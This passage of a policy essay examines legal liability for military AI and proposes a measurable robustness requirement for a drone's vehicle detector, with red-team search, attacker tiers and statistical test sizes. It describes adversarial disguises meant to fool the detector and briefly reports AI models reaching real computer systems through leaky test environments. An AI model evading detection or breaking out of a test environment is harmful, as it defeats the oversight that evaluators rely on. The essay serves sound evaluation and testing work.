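3. The supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government didn't.

A performance figure alone gives a contractor limited protection, though "find 80% of trucks under this net" seems to meet the first condition better than "be robust" because it is more precise. The Court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. A state could still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer could meet both obligations. The 80% figure is like the cooling capacity, so it probably wouldn't defeat a claim that the company should have added a warning for unfamiliar paint patterns.

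The company would have a stronger defense if the government had specified the disputed feature. Suppose the government decides that the detector should mark a vehicle only when its confidence score is at least 0.7, to limit false alarms. A dead soldier's family argues that a setting of 0.5 would have marked the truck that killed him. The family is then challenging the government's choice, as Boyle's father did with the hatch. A company that sells an off-the-shelf language model has a weaker defense, because the Court said that ordering stock equipment by model number doesn't show a significant government interest in each of its features.

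The third condition gives the company a reason to disclose bad test results, because it could lose the defense if its engineers know that paint hides trucks and don't tell the government. Under the second condition, it could also lose the defense by missing a threshold, since a detector that finds 55% of targets doesn't conform to a specification of 80%.

(Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. For an AI system with millions of learned numbers inside it, that worry seems even more justified.)

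The 2026 decision increased the legal risk to contractors. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the question was whether the federal interests behind the combatant activities exception could also block claims against a contractor that had breached its contract and violated military orders.

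The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Hencely. It held that working in a war zone doesn't give a contractor blanket protection, and that the earlier defense applies only when the government directed the contractor to do the thing at issue. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were poised to reconsider how they handle risk and pricing.

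The case concerned a service contract, not the sale of equipment, so its effect on AI suppliers is uncertain. But a company whose detector misses a threshold in its contract would struggle to argue that the government told it to deliver a worse detector. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that such lawsuits could force the government to hand over sensitive documents and let lawyers cross-examine commanders. In a case about a detector, those documents could include its test results.

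### Certifying a figure

Contractors also face claims from the government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

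Suppose a company certifies that its detector finds 80% of trucks under netting, but it found only 55% in the company's own tests. If the government's loss is $10 million, the company could owe $30 million before penalties. A whistleblower would need little more than the test log to show that the certificate was false. If the company had promised only a "robust" detector, lawyers could argue for years about what the word meant.

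A company doesn't commit fraud by making an honest mistake. If the detector found 85% in a fair test and an enemy later invented a better disguise, the original certificate was still true. A false statement must also be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. A company that openly reports 74% and gets the government's agreement is therefore much safer than one that rounds it up to 80%.

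Process requirements can also expose companies to liability for false certification. In 2022, Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in government contracts. A company could similarly face liability for certifying that it had assessed adversarial threats when it hadn't, although a false certification is harder to prove when the requirement is an activity rather than a numerical threshold.

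### British claims over equipment

British soldiers can sue their own ministry for negligence, so a missed threshold is more of a legal risk in Britain. *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned deaths and injuries in Iraq. After one British tank fired on another, some claimants argued that the ministry should have given the tanks better equipment for telling friend from foe. Others argued that it should have given soldiers better protection against roadside bombs than the lightly armored Snatch Land Rover.

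The ministry relied partly on combat immunity, which protects it from negligence claims over acts during active operations. The UK Supreme Court, by four votes to three, interpreted this immunity narrowly and let the negligence claims go to trial, without deciding whether the ministry had been negligent. The majority reasoned that people who train soldiers or choose equipment have time to think, unlike people under fire. They also warned lower courts against imposing unrealistic or overly burdensome duties on the ministry.

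Officials choose a vehicle detector long before an enemy hides from it, so combat immunity might well not apply. If a project required 80% and then accepted 55%, a claimant could present the threshold as the ministry's own view of what was acceptable. This wouldn't automatically prove negligence, but the ministry would need a good explanation. (Since 2021, British law has generally barred such claims over overseas operations after six years.)

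British safety law has a different test. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had interpreted the phrase as requiring a comparison of the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. An employer may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

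If retraining the detector on painted trucks would cost £200,000 and probably prevent one death, the ministry would struggle to call the expense grossly disproportionate. It would have a strong case if the same improvement cost £500 million. The duty therefore has no fixed passing score. A project that reached 80% could still have done too little if another week of training would have brought it to 95%.

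This gives drafters a good reason to be wary of thresholds, because a project might treat 80% as permission to stop improving. But a threshold can serve as a minimum, with a duty to do better where reasonably practicable. Britain's workplace safety regulator has long used this approach. It suggests a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as the tolerable limit for most workers in high-risk jobs, and still expects employers to reduce risks below that. The ministry also can't show that an improvement was impracticable without measuring how bad the weakness is.

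Breaching the act has milder legal consequences for the ministry than for a company. Prosecutors can't charge the Crown under the act, but the regulator can formally censure it.

### Paperwork as protection

The Nimrod Review, an independent report by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, is a warning to officials who think a documented process is safer than a numerical threshold. It examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, a set of documents meant to identify its hazards and show that the risks were acceptable.

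Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The people involved had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a box-ticking exercise. He criticized the ministry, BAE Systems and the consultancy QinetiQ, and named ten individuals.

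The paperwork therefore protected neither the crew nor the officials who had signed it. A file showing that someone "assessed adversarial threats" to the detector could also fail to protect anyone if nobody had tried to fool the detector with paint. However, the safety case also rated a fuel leak as improbable when the fleet had dozens a year. A robustness figure would be just as worthless if nobody compared it with results in the field.

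### What a weapons reviewer must determine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain. The United States isn't a party to it, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

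A reviewer asks, among other things, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The law sets no minimum accuracy. If the vehicle detector only suggests where an operator should look, lawyers could disagree about whether it needs a review. The case for a review is much stronger if the detector chooses targets for a missile.

Suppose this missile mistakes a civilian bus for a military truck one time in 200 under normal conditions. An enemy who wants to discredit the attacking army sticks patterns on buses, and the rate rises to one in five. A reviewer who saw only the first figure might approve the missile for use in towns, while one who saw both might restrict it to areas without civilians or require a person to confirm each target.

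How much enemy deception a reviewer has to consider is debatable. Under the usual interpretation, a review covers a weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to anticipate every possible misuse. But enemies normally try to deceive targeting systems in war, so known deceptions seem to belong in the review.

The measured rate could expose the state to liability if it used the missile in a town anyway. Commanders have to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and the state would find it very hard to defend the strike if it knew the missile hit one bus in five. The rate could also become evidence in a criminal case against an individual. But the state would be in a strong legal position if it had measured the problem and restricted the missile, and not measuring would make its legal review look careless. States also don't have to publish their reviews, so a claimant might never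 see the figure.

### Governments and contractors

Fear of liability is a weak explanation for why the American government sets no robustness thresholds. The government already requires adversarial testing of AI systems and reports of the results, and a bad result is more damaging in court than a threshold. Its protections against liability are also strongest in combat. The 2026 decision on contractors can't explain the wording of the three manuals, because all three came out before it.

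Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation for Britain, where soldiers can sue over equipment, than for the United States, where they can't sue the government for such injuries. But Britain requires projects to set performance targets and the United States does not, which is the reverse of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits were the main reason for leaving out numbers. Two countries are a small sample, and officials may misjudge their legal risk or worry more about a public inquiry than a court. Still, no public evidence shows that lawyers removed a number from either country's rules.

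Contractors have better reasons to resist a numerical threshold. Missing it could weaken their defense against lawsuits by injured soldiers, and falsely certifying that they met it could cost them three times the government's losses. They may therefore ask for vague wording or charge more for a firm promise. But liability for a missed threshold may not be their main legal worry. Hogan Lovells's advice on British defense AI contracts concentrates on disputes over who controls the product's use and doesn't discuss missed robustness figures. Contractors also don't write department policy, so their caution could explain why a particular contract lacks a threshold, but not why the manuals don't require one.

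## What a measurable requirement would need

A robustness requirement for the drone's vehicle detector could fit in one paragraph:

> In daylight over farmland, the drone and its operator must report at least 80% of military trucks within two minutes of each truck coming into view, with no more than two false reports per flight hour. The program must show this 80% detection rate with 95% confidence against the best disguise an independent red team can find in six weeks with $50,000 and a copy of the detector. If the drone fails this test, only the milestone decision authority may approve its use, in writing and for up to six months. The program must repeat the test when the detector or the camera changes, when the enemy adopts a new disguise, and at least once a year.

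The figures are invented, and a real program would choose its own with advice from operators and intelligence staff. The paragraph is long for a requirement, but dropping any part of it would let a weak detector pass or let everyone ignore a bad result.

### What to count

The requirement counts trucks that the crew reports in time to act, because a commander can't use a detector's score on individual video frames to predict how many trucks the drone will find. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI similarly recommends mapping a model's metrics to mission metrics. If the requirement set only a frame-level score, engineers could raise the score by making the detector follow visible trucks more steadily, even if it found no additional trucks.

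Without the limit on false reports, the detector could reach 80% by marking every shed. The limit needs its own test. A crew that makes two false reports an hour would average 20 in ten flight hours, and would make 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. So if the crew makes 12 or fewer in a ten-hour test, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below two an hour.

The program also has to define which disguises the red team may use. Any detector will miss a truck parked in a barn, and the contractor could fairly object if the test counted that as a failure. One solution is to limit the test to failures that better software could fix, by allowing only disguises that leave the truck able to drive and visible to a trained observer who watches the same video and knows where to look.

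### Who the attacker is

The requirement names the attacker's knowledge, access, time and budget. Common Criteria evaluators already score attackers in roughly this way, but a program could begin with three simple tiers:

| Attacker | Knowledge and access | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck crew | Knows that drones are looking for trucks | One day | $500 |
| Field engineers | Have a copy of the detector from a crashed drone | Six weeks | $50,000 |
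| State laboratory | Has a copy of the detector and its training data | One year | $5 million |

The sample requirement uses the middle tier because some drones will crash in enemy territory. If it didn't name a tier, the contractor could plan for the truck crew while the testers planned for the state laboratory. They could honestly report different detection rates, perhaps 90% and 15%, and have no way to decide which one counted.

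Naming the attacker also shows what the test doesn't cover. These field engineers can't access the training data, so data poisoning needs a separate requirement, and someone has to check that the two requirements don't leave out other attacks. Kapusta and colleagues describe how such a gap can happen. A team that tests for network break-ins looks only for familiar software flaws, a safety board checks the mechanical parts, and neither asks whether a misleading sensor input could make the system do something dangerous.

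### A red team that can adapt

Testers usually choose a set of conditions in advance, test each one, and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that this method tends to make machine learning systems look more predictable than they are, and can miss their worst failures. It recommends sequential red-teaming to find those, with each result guiding the next attempt. For the drone, this could work in three steps:

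1. **Search.** For six weeks, the red team tries disguises, mostly in simulation, and keeps improving the ones that work best.
2. **Freeze.** The team picks its best disguise and writes instructions that someone else could follow.
3. **Confirm.** Testers apply that disguise to trucks the team hasn't used, at new sites, and count how many the crew reports.

The last step keeps the test fair to the contractor. Suppose the detector finds 90% of trucks under every disguise, and the red team tries 20 disguises on five trucks each. There is about an 82% chance that at least one disguise will seem to cut detection to 60% or lower just by luck. Retesting that disguise on fresh trucks would show that it is no better than the others.

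The guidebook notes that tools for automated attack searches assume the program has an accredited simulation. A pattern that fools simulated cameras might not fool real ones, so the team should try its best few disguises on real trucks before it commits to one.

The red team shouldn't work for the contractor, who would prefer that the team fail. The program could also pay the team a bonus if the confirmed detection rate falls below 80%. Testing against a fixed list of disguises instead of using a red team would mostly measure how well the contractor prepared for that list.

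### How many trucks to hide

The smallest test that can show at least 80% detection with 95% confidence uses 14 trucks and allows no misses. A detector with a true rate of exactly 80% would find all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). A test that allows one miss needs 22 trucks.

A good detector would often fail these small tests. One that really finds 92% of trucks would find all 14 only about 31% of the time, and would pass the 22-truck test about 47% of the time. The contractor might spend a year fixing a detector that already met the requirement.

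A larger test solves most of this problem. For a test with n trucks that allows c misses, the chance that a detector with miss rate q passes is:

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trucks the crew misses. The program needs a test that gives no more than 5% when q is 0.20 and at least 80% when q is 0.08. The smallest one uses 57 trucks and allows six misses. (A 50-truck test that allows five misses comes very close, at 79%.)

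| Trucks | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 80% | If 85% | If 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 10% | 31% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 14% | 47% |
| 57 | 6 | 4.5% | 23% | 83% |
| 94 | 12 | 4.7% | 33% | 96% |

A detector with a true rate of 85% meets the requirement but usually fails even the 94-truck test. A contractor who reads "80% with 95% confidence" should therefore aim for a true rate above 90%, and the program should expect to pay for that.

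If the requirement left out the confidence level, testers could hide five trucks and declare success when the detector found four. A detector with a true detection rate of only 60% would find at least four out of five about a third of the time.

All these figures assume that each truck is an independent trial, and testers will probably break this assumption more often than any other. It's cheaper to hide ten trucks in one field and fly over them once, but the ten results will share the same light, weather and operator. A common correction divides the number of trucks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trucks per flight and ρ is the correlation between results on the same flight. With 60 trucks on six flights and a correlation of 0.2, the test gives only about as much information as 21 independent trucks.

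### Five disguises instead of one

The program might require the detector to pass against five disguises, such as three nets and two paint patterns. Suppose its true detection rate is 92% under each one. With the 57-truck test, it passes against any one disguise 83% of the time, but against all five only about 40% of the time (0.83⁵). With the 14-truck test, it would pass against all five about three times in a thousand.

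To give this detector at least an 80% chance overall, the program would need to run the 94-truck test for every disguise. That would take 470 trucks, more than eight times as many as for a single disguise. If testers can hide and film ten trucks a day, the work would take 47 days instead of six.

The program can't save effort by testing one disguise thoroughly, because testers who hid 1,000 trucks under the same kind of net would still know almost nothing about how paint affects the system.

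To learn about disguises in general, testers have to treat each disguise as one trial. If they could draw five at random from everything the enemy might use, and the detector withstood all five, they could say with 95% confidence only that it withstands at least 55% of such disguises (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show at least 80% with the same confidence, it would have to withstand 14 out of 14. Even these figures are optimistic, because the enemy won't choose disguises at random. The sample requirement therefore has testers look for the single worst disguise instead of averaging over many.

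### After the test

In the 57-truck test, the drone passes if the crew misses six trucks or fewer. If the crew misses 18 or more, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 80%. If it misses between seven and 17, the result is inconclusive.

The middle outcome will cause the most arguments. A crew that misses seven trucks has found 88% of them, and the contractor will point out that this is above 80%. The sample requirement says the program "must show" the 80%, so an unclear result counts as a failure. If the program would rather respond to an unclear result by hiding more trucks, it should write the rules for doing so before the test begins.

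The requirement should also limit retests. A detector with a true rate of exactly 80% has a 4.5% chance of passing the test on one attempt, but about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. After a failure, the company should have to change the detector before retesting it.

Troops will sometimes need the drone even though it failed the test, so the requirement should name the official who can sign a waiver. Otherwise the program manager can look for someone willing to accept the result, or treat the lack of an objection as approval. The waiver should record the measured detection rate, why troops need the drone anyway, and what they will do about the weakness, such as having a second person watch the raw video. It should also expire, because an emergency exception can easily become permanent.

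The official should be able to waive the passing score but not the test. If the drone is used in war with a 55% detection rate, its crews can plan around that figure only if someone has run the test.

Current American policy makes this distinction harder to protect. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including those on testing. A robustness requirement in a manual or a program document would presumably be non-statutory, so the board might be able to waive it entirely before any testing took place. Congress could prevent that by putting the duty to test into law while letting programs set and revise the score.

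Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office responsible for it. Naming a waiver authority for a whole class of systems would be hard until that office is chosen.

### When a pass expires

*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a slide deck from the Pentagon's AI office, says that testing "cannot stop at deployment". The 2025 guidebook adds that if a system keeps learning, repeat tests have to cover its worst performance as well as its average, because retraining can improve one and harm the other.

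A retest requirement should list specific events, because a vague promise to "monitor performance" gives nobody a reason to stop using the drone. For the detector, the list could include:

- a change to the model, the camera, the usual flying height or the confidence setting at which the detector marks a vehicle
- a new enemy disguise, a newly published attack, or evidence that the enemy has stronger capabilities than the attacker in the requirement
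- poor results in routine checks
- the discovery of a fault in the original test

Ordinary footage doesn't reveal which trucks the crew missed, so routine checks would require the unit to hide some of its own trucks and fly over them. Suppose it hides 20 a month under a standard net and orders a retest if the crew finds fewer than 15 in each of two consecutive months. A healthy detector with a true detection rate of 85% would fail a single check about 7% of the time, so a rule based on one bad month would more likely than not cause a false alarm each year. Under the two-month rule, the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of months is only about 0.5%. If the true rate fell to 60%, the rule would trigger a retest within two months about 76% of the time.

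Faults in the original test are a realistic worry. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes several cybersecurity evaluations in which AI models reached real computer systems because test environments that were supposed to be closed weren't. It suggests that buyers should be able to find out later whether a faulty setup affected their own results. For the drone, the contract could require testers to record the version of the detector, the settings, the exact disguise and who approved the setup. If someone later finds that the paint had faded before the test, the records would show which results to discard.

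Retests could become very expensive if the company updates the detector every month, since 57 trucks a month is 684 a year. A cheaper approach would be to run each new version on footage from the last field test, and return to the field only if the score falls by more than a few points. The red team should still search for new disguises once a year, because the footage contains only the old ones.

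### Alternatives to a single passing score

The program could require that a disguise lower the detection rate by no more than, say, 10 percentage points. The drop directly measures how much harm the attack does, but a limit on it can pass a poor detector and fail a better one. A detector that finds 60% of bare trucks and 55% of netted ones would pass, while one that finds 98% and 85% would fail. This requirement also takes more testing, because both rates are uncertain. If the true rates were 95% and 92%, the program would need to film roughly 150 bare trucks and 150 netted ones to have an 80% chance of passing. Using the same trucks with and without the net would reduce that number. The National Academies committee expected users to judge an AI system against how well the job was done before they had AI. By that standard, a detector with a small drop would still fall short if soldiers watching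 the video used to find more trucks than it does now.

**Minimum attacker effort.** The requirement could instead specify that pushing the detection rate below 60% must take an expert team at least six weeks. This makes sense to a commander, who can't make the drone impossible to fool but can make fooling it slow and difficult. But one red team's failure is weak evidence, because even if half of all comparable teams would succeed within six weeks, a single team would still fail half the time. Five separate teams would all have to fail to show with 95% confidence that fewer than half would succeed. And after a single success, the enemy could give the pattern to every truck crew, which could make the effort needed to find it irrelevant.

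A requirement could make a program measure and report its detection rate against a named attacker without setting a passing score. Officials would decide what to do about the result. Developers would have less reason to train for a particular score, and comparable figures would build up across programs. After ten detectors had gone through the same test, the Pentagon would know whether 80% was easy, ambitious or impossible. The drawback is that a result of 20% wouldn't automatically stop the program. Still, this would be a clear improvement on current American policy, which requires adversarial testing but not any particular figure.

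Thresholds could vary by risk tier. Testers might need 80% confidence that a drone that only suggests where to look can withstand the truck crew, but 99% confidence that one that cues a missile can withstand the state laboratory. If the test allows no misses, 80% confidence takes eight trucks, 95% takes 14 and 99% takes 21, so most of the extra cost comes from the stronger red team. A program manager who could save a year of red-teaming by describing a drone as advisory has a strong incentive to do that, so someone outside the program should assign the tier.

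These options work well together. A mandatory figure could apply to every system immediately, and risk-based thresholds could follow once there are enough results to set them sensibly. The limit on the drop seems the least useful on its own.

### Efforts that could supply the parts

In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on many AI systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, is meant to produce a harness that can assess any AI system from any vendor against criteria the government sets, on both classified and unclassified networks.

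Several parts of the request match the sample requirement. The government wants automated red-teaming, which could help with the search step, and continuous monitoring that evaluates new models automatically, which could help with retests. It also wants a simulation of degraded networks and benchmarks that are hard to game. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) adds that evaluators should check whether people and AI together do better than either alone, which is close to counting the trucks the crew reports.

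The government also wants each benchmark to have clear scoring criteria and a baseline from open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. A baseline would help a program judge whether requiring 80% is reasonable. However, scoring criteria only determine how to count a success, and none of these three accounts mentions a passing score or a standard set of attackers.

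This may be partly because the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that published the request, writes such requests more broadly than ordinary solicitations so that companies can propose their own solutions. Companies first send a short brief, then make a pitch, and then write a full proposal. Responses were due by March 24, and the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us* says awards often follow within 60 to 90 days. That would have meant June, but neither agency seems to have announced a winner.

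The harness would probably help more with the language model that summarizes drone reports than with the vehicle detector. The red-teaming described in the request includes "adversarial prompts", which a computer can send by the thousand, but testing the detector on painted trucks requires a test range.

Other efforts are at an earlier stage or cover less. In January, the Defense Intelligence Agency (2026) asked companies for information about testing AI continuously, a request that may not lead to a purchase. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see the data, training for the test will be much harder.

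There are also few military tests to run on such platforms. Defense accounts for only about 2% of AI benchmarks, and most of those cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*. The Pentagon's AI office has published testing guidelines but has no active collection of benchmarks for military tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making such benchmarks a formal part of defense testing and using them to screen out weak systems before purchase.

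Britain has most of the necessary skills, but they are scattered. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade association techUK, lists the Defence AI Centre, the AI Security Institute, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and specialist companies, and calls them fragmented and under-resourced. It reports more than 400 AI initiatives across the ministry. A six-week red-team search of each one every year would require about 50 full-time red teams. That seems unrealistic, and is probably the best practical argument for setting requirements by risk tier.

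### The case against thresholds

A passing score can make people trust a system too much. Suppose the detector finds 80% of trucks under the tested disguise, and an operator who keeps watching the raw video spots half of the trucks it misses. Together they find 90%. If the operator hears that the drone "passed" and stops watching, they find 80%, which is still acceptable. Then the enemy switches to a paint pattern that cuts the detector's rate to 20%. With a watchful operator, the total would be 60%, but with a trusting one it would be only 20%, so the loss from trusting the score grows from 10 percentage points to 40.

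*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that, for AI in general, static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about real-world performance, and that evaluation should be continuous. Retests and field checks answer part of this objection. Reporting the actual figure and the disguise to the operators, instead of the word "passed", would answer some more of it.

The second objection is delay. Under the January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon is supposed to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. A six-week red-team search alone would miss that deadline. The deadline should probably take priority for a model that drafts routine memos, but it is much harder to defend for a model used in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry note that US forces used a language model to help generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's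 campaign against Iran.

They also argue that rushed evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects even though its AI policy set no robustness threshold. Testing does cause some delay, but a program can limit it by starting the search while the detector is still in development and by letting troops use the drone under a temporary waiver.

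The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a threshold can shift effort from studying the enemy to passing the test. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of an office that gets sloppy forms because it rewards workers for the number they process. A program manager who must meet an 80% threshold has a similar incentive to spend money on passing. Each truck that testers hide to narrow a confidence interval uses money that could instead pay analysts to find out what the enemy is putting on its trucks this month.

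This objection applies most to a long list of fixed disguises and least to a red team that can adapt, because the red team's job is to think like the enemy. The red team's search would be useful even without a threshold, since the crews would learn which disguises to watch for. A program that can afford the six-week search or the 470 trucks, but not both, should choose the search.
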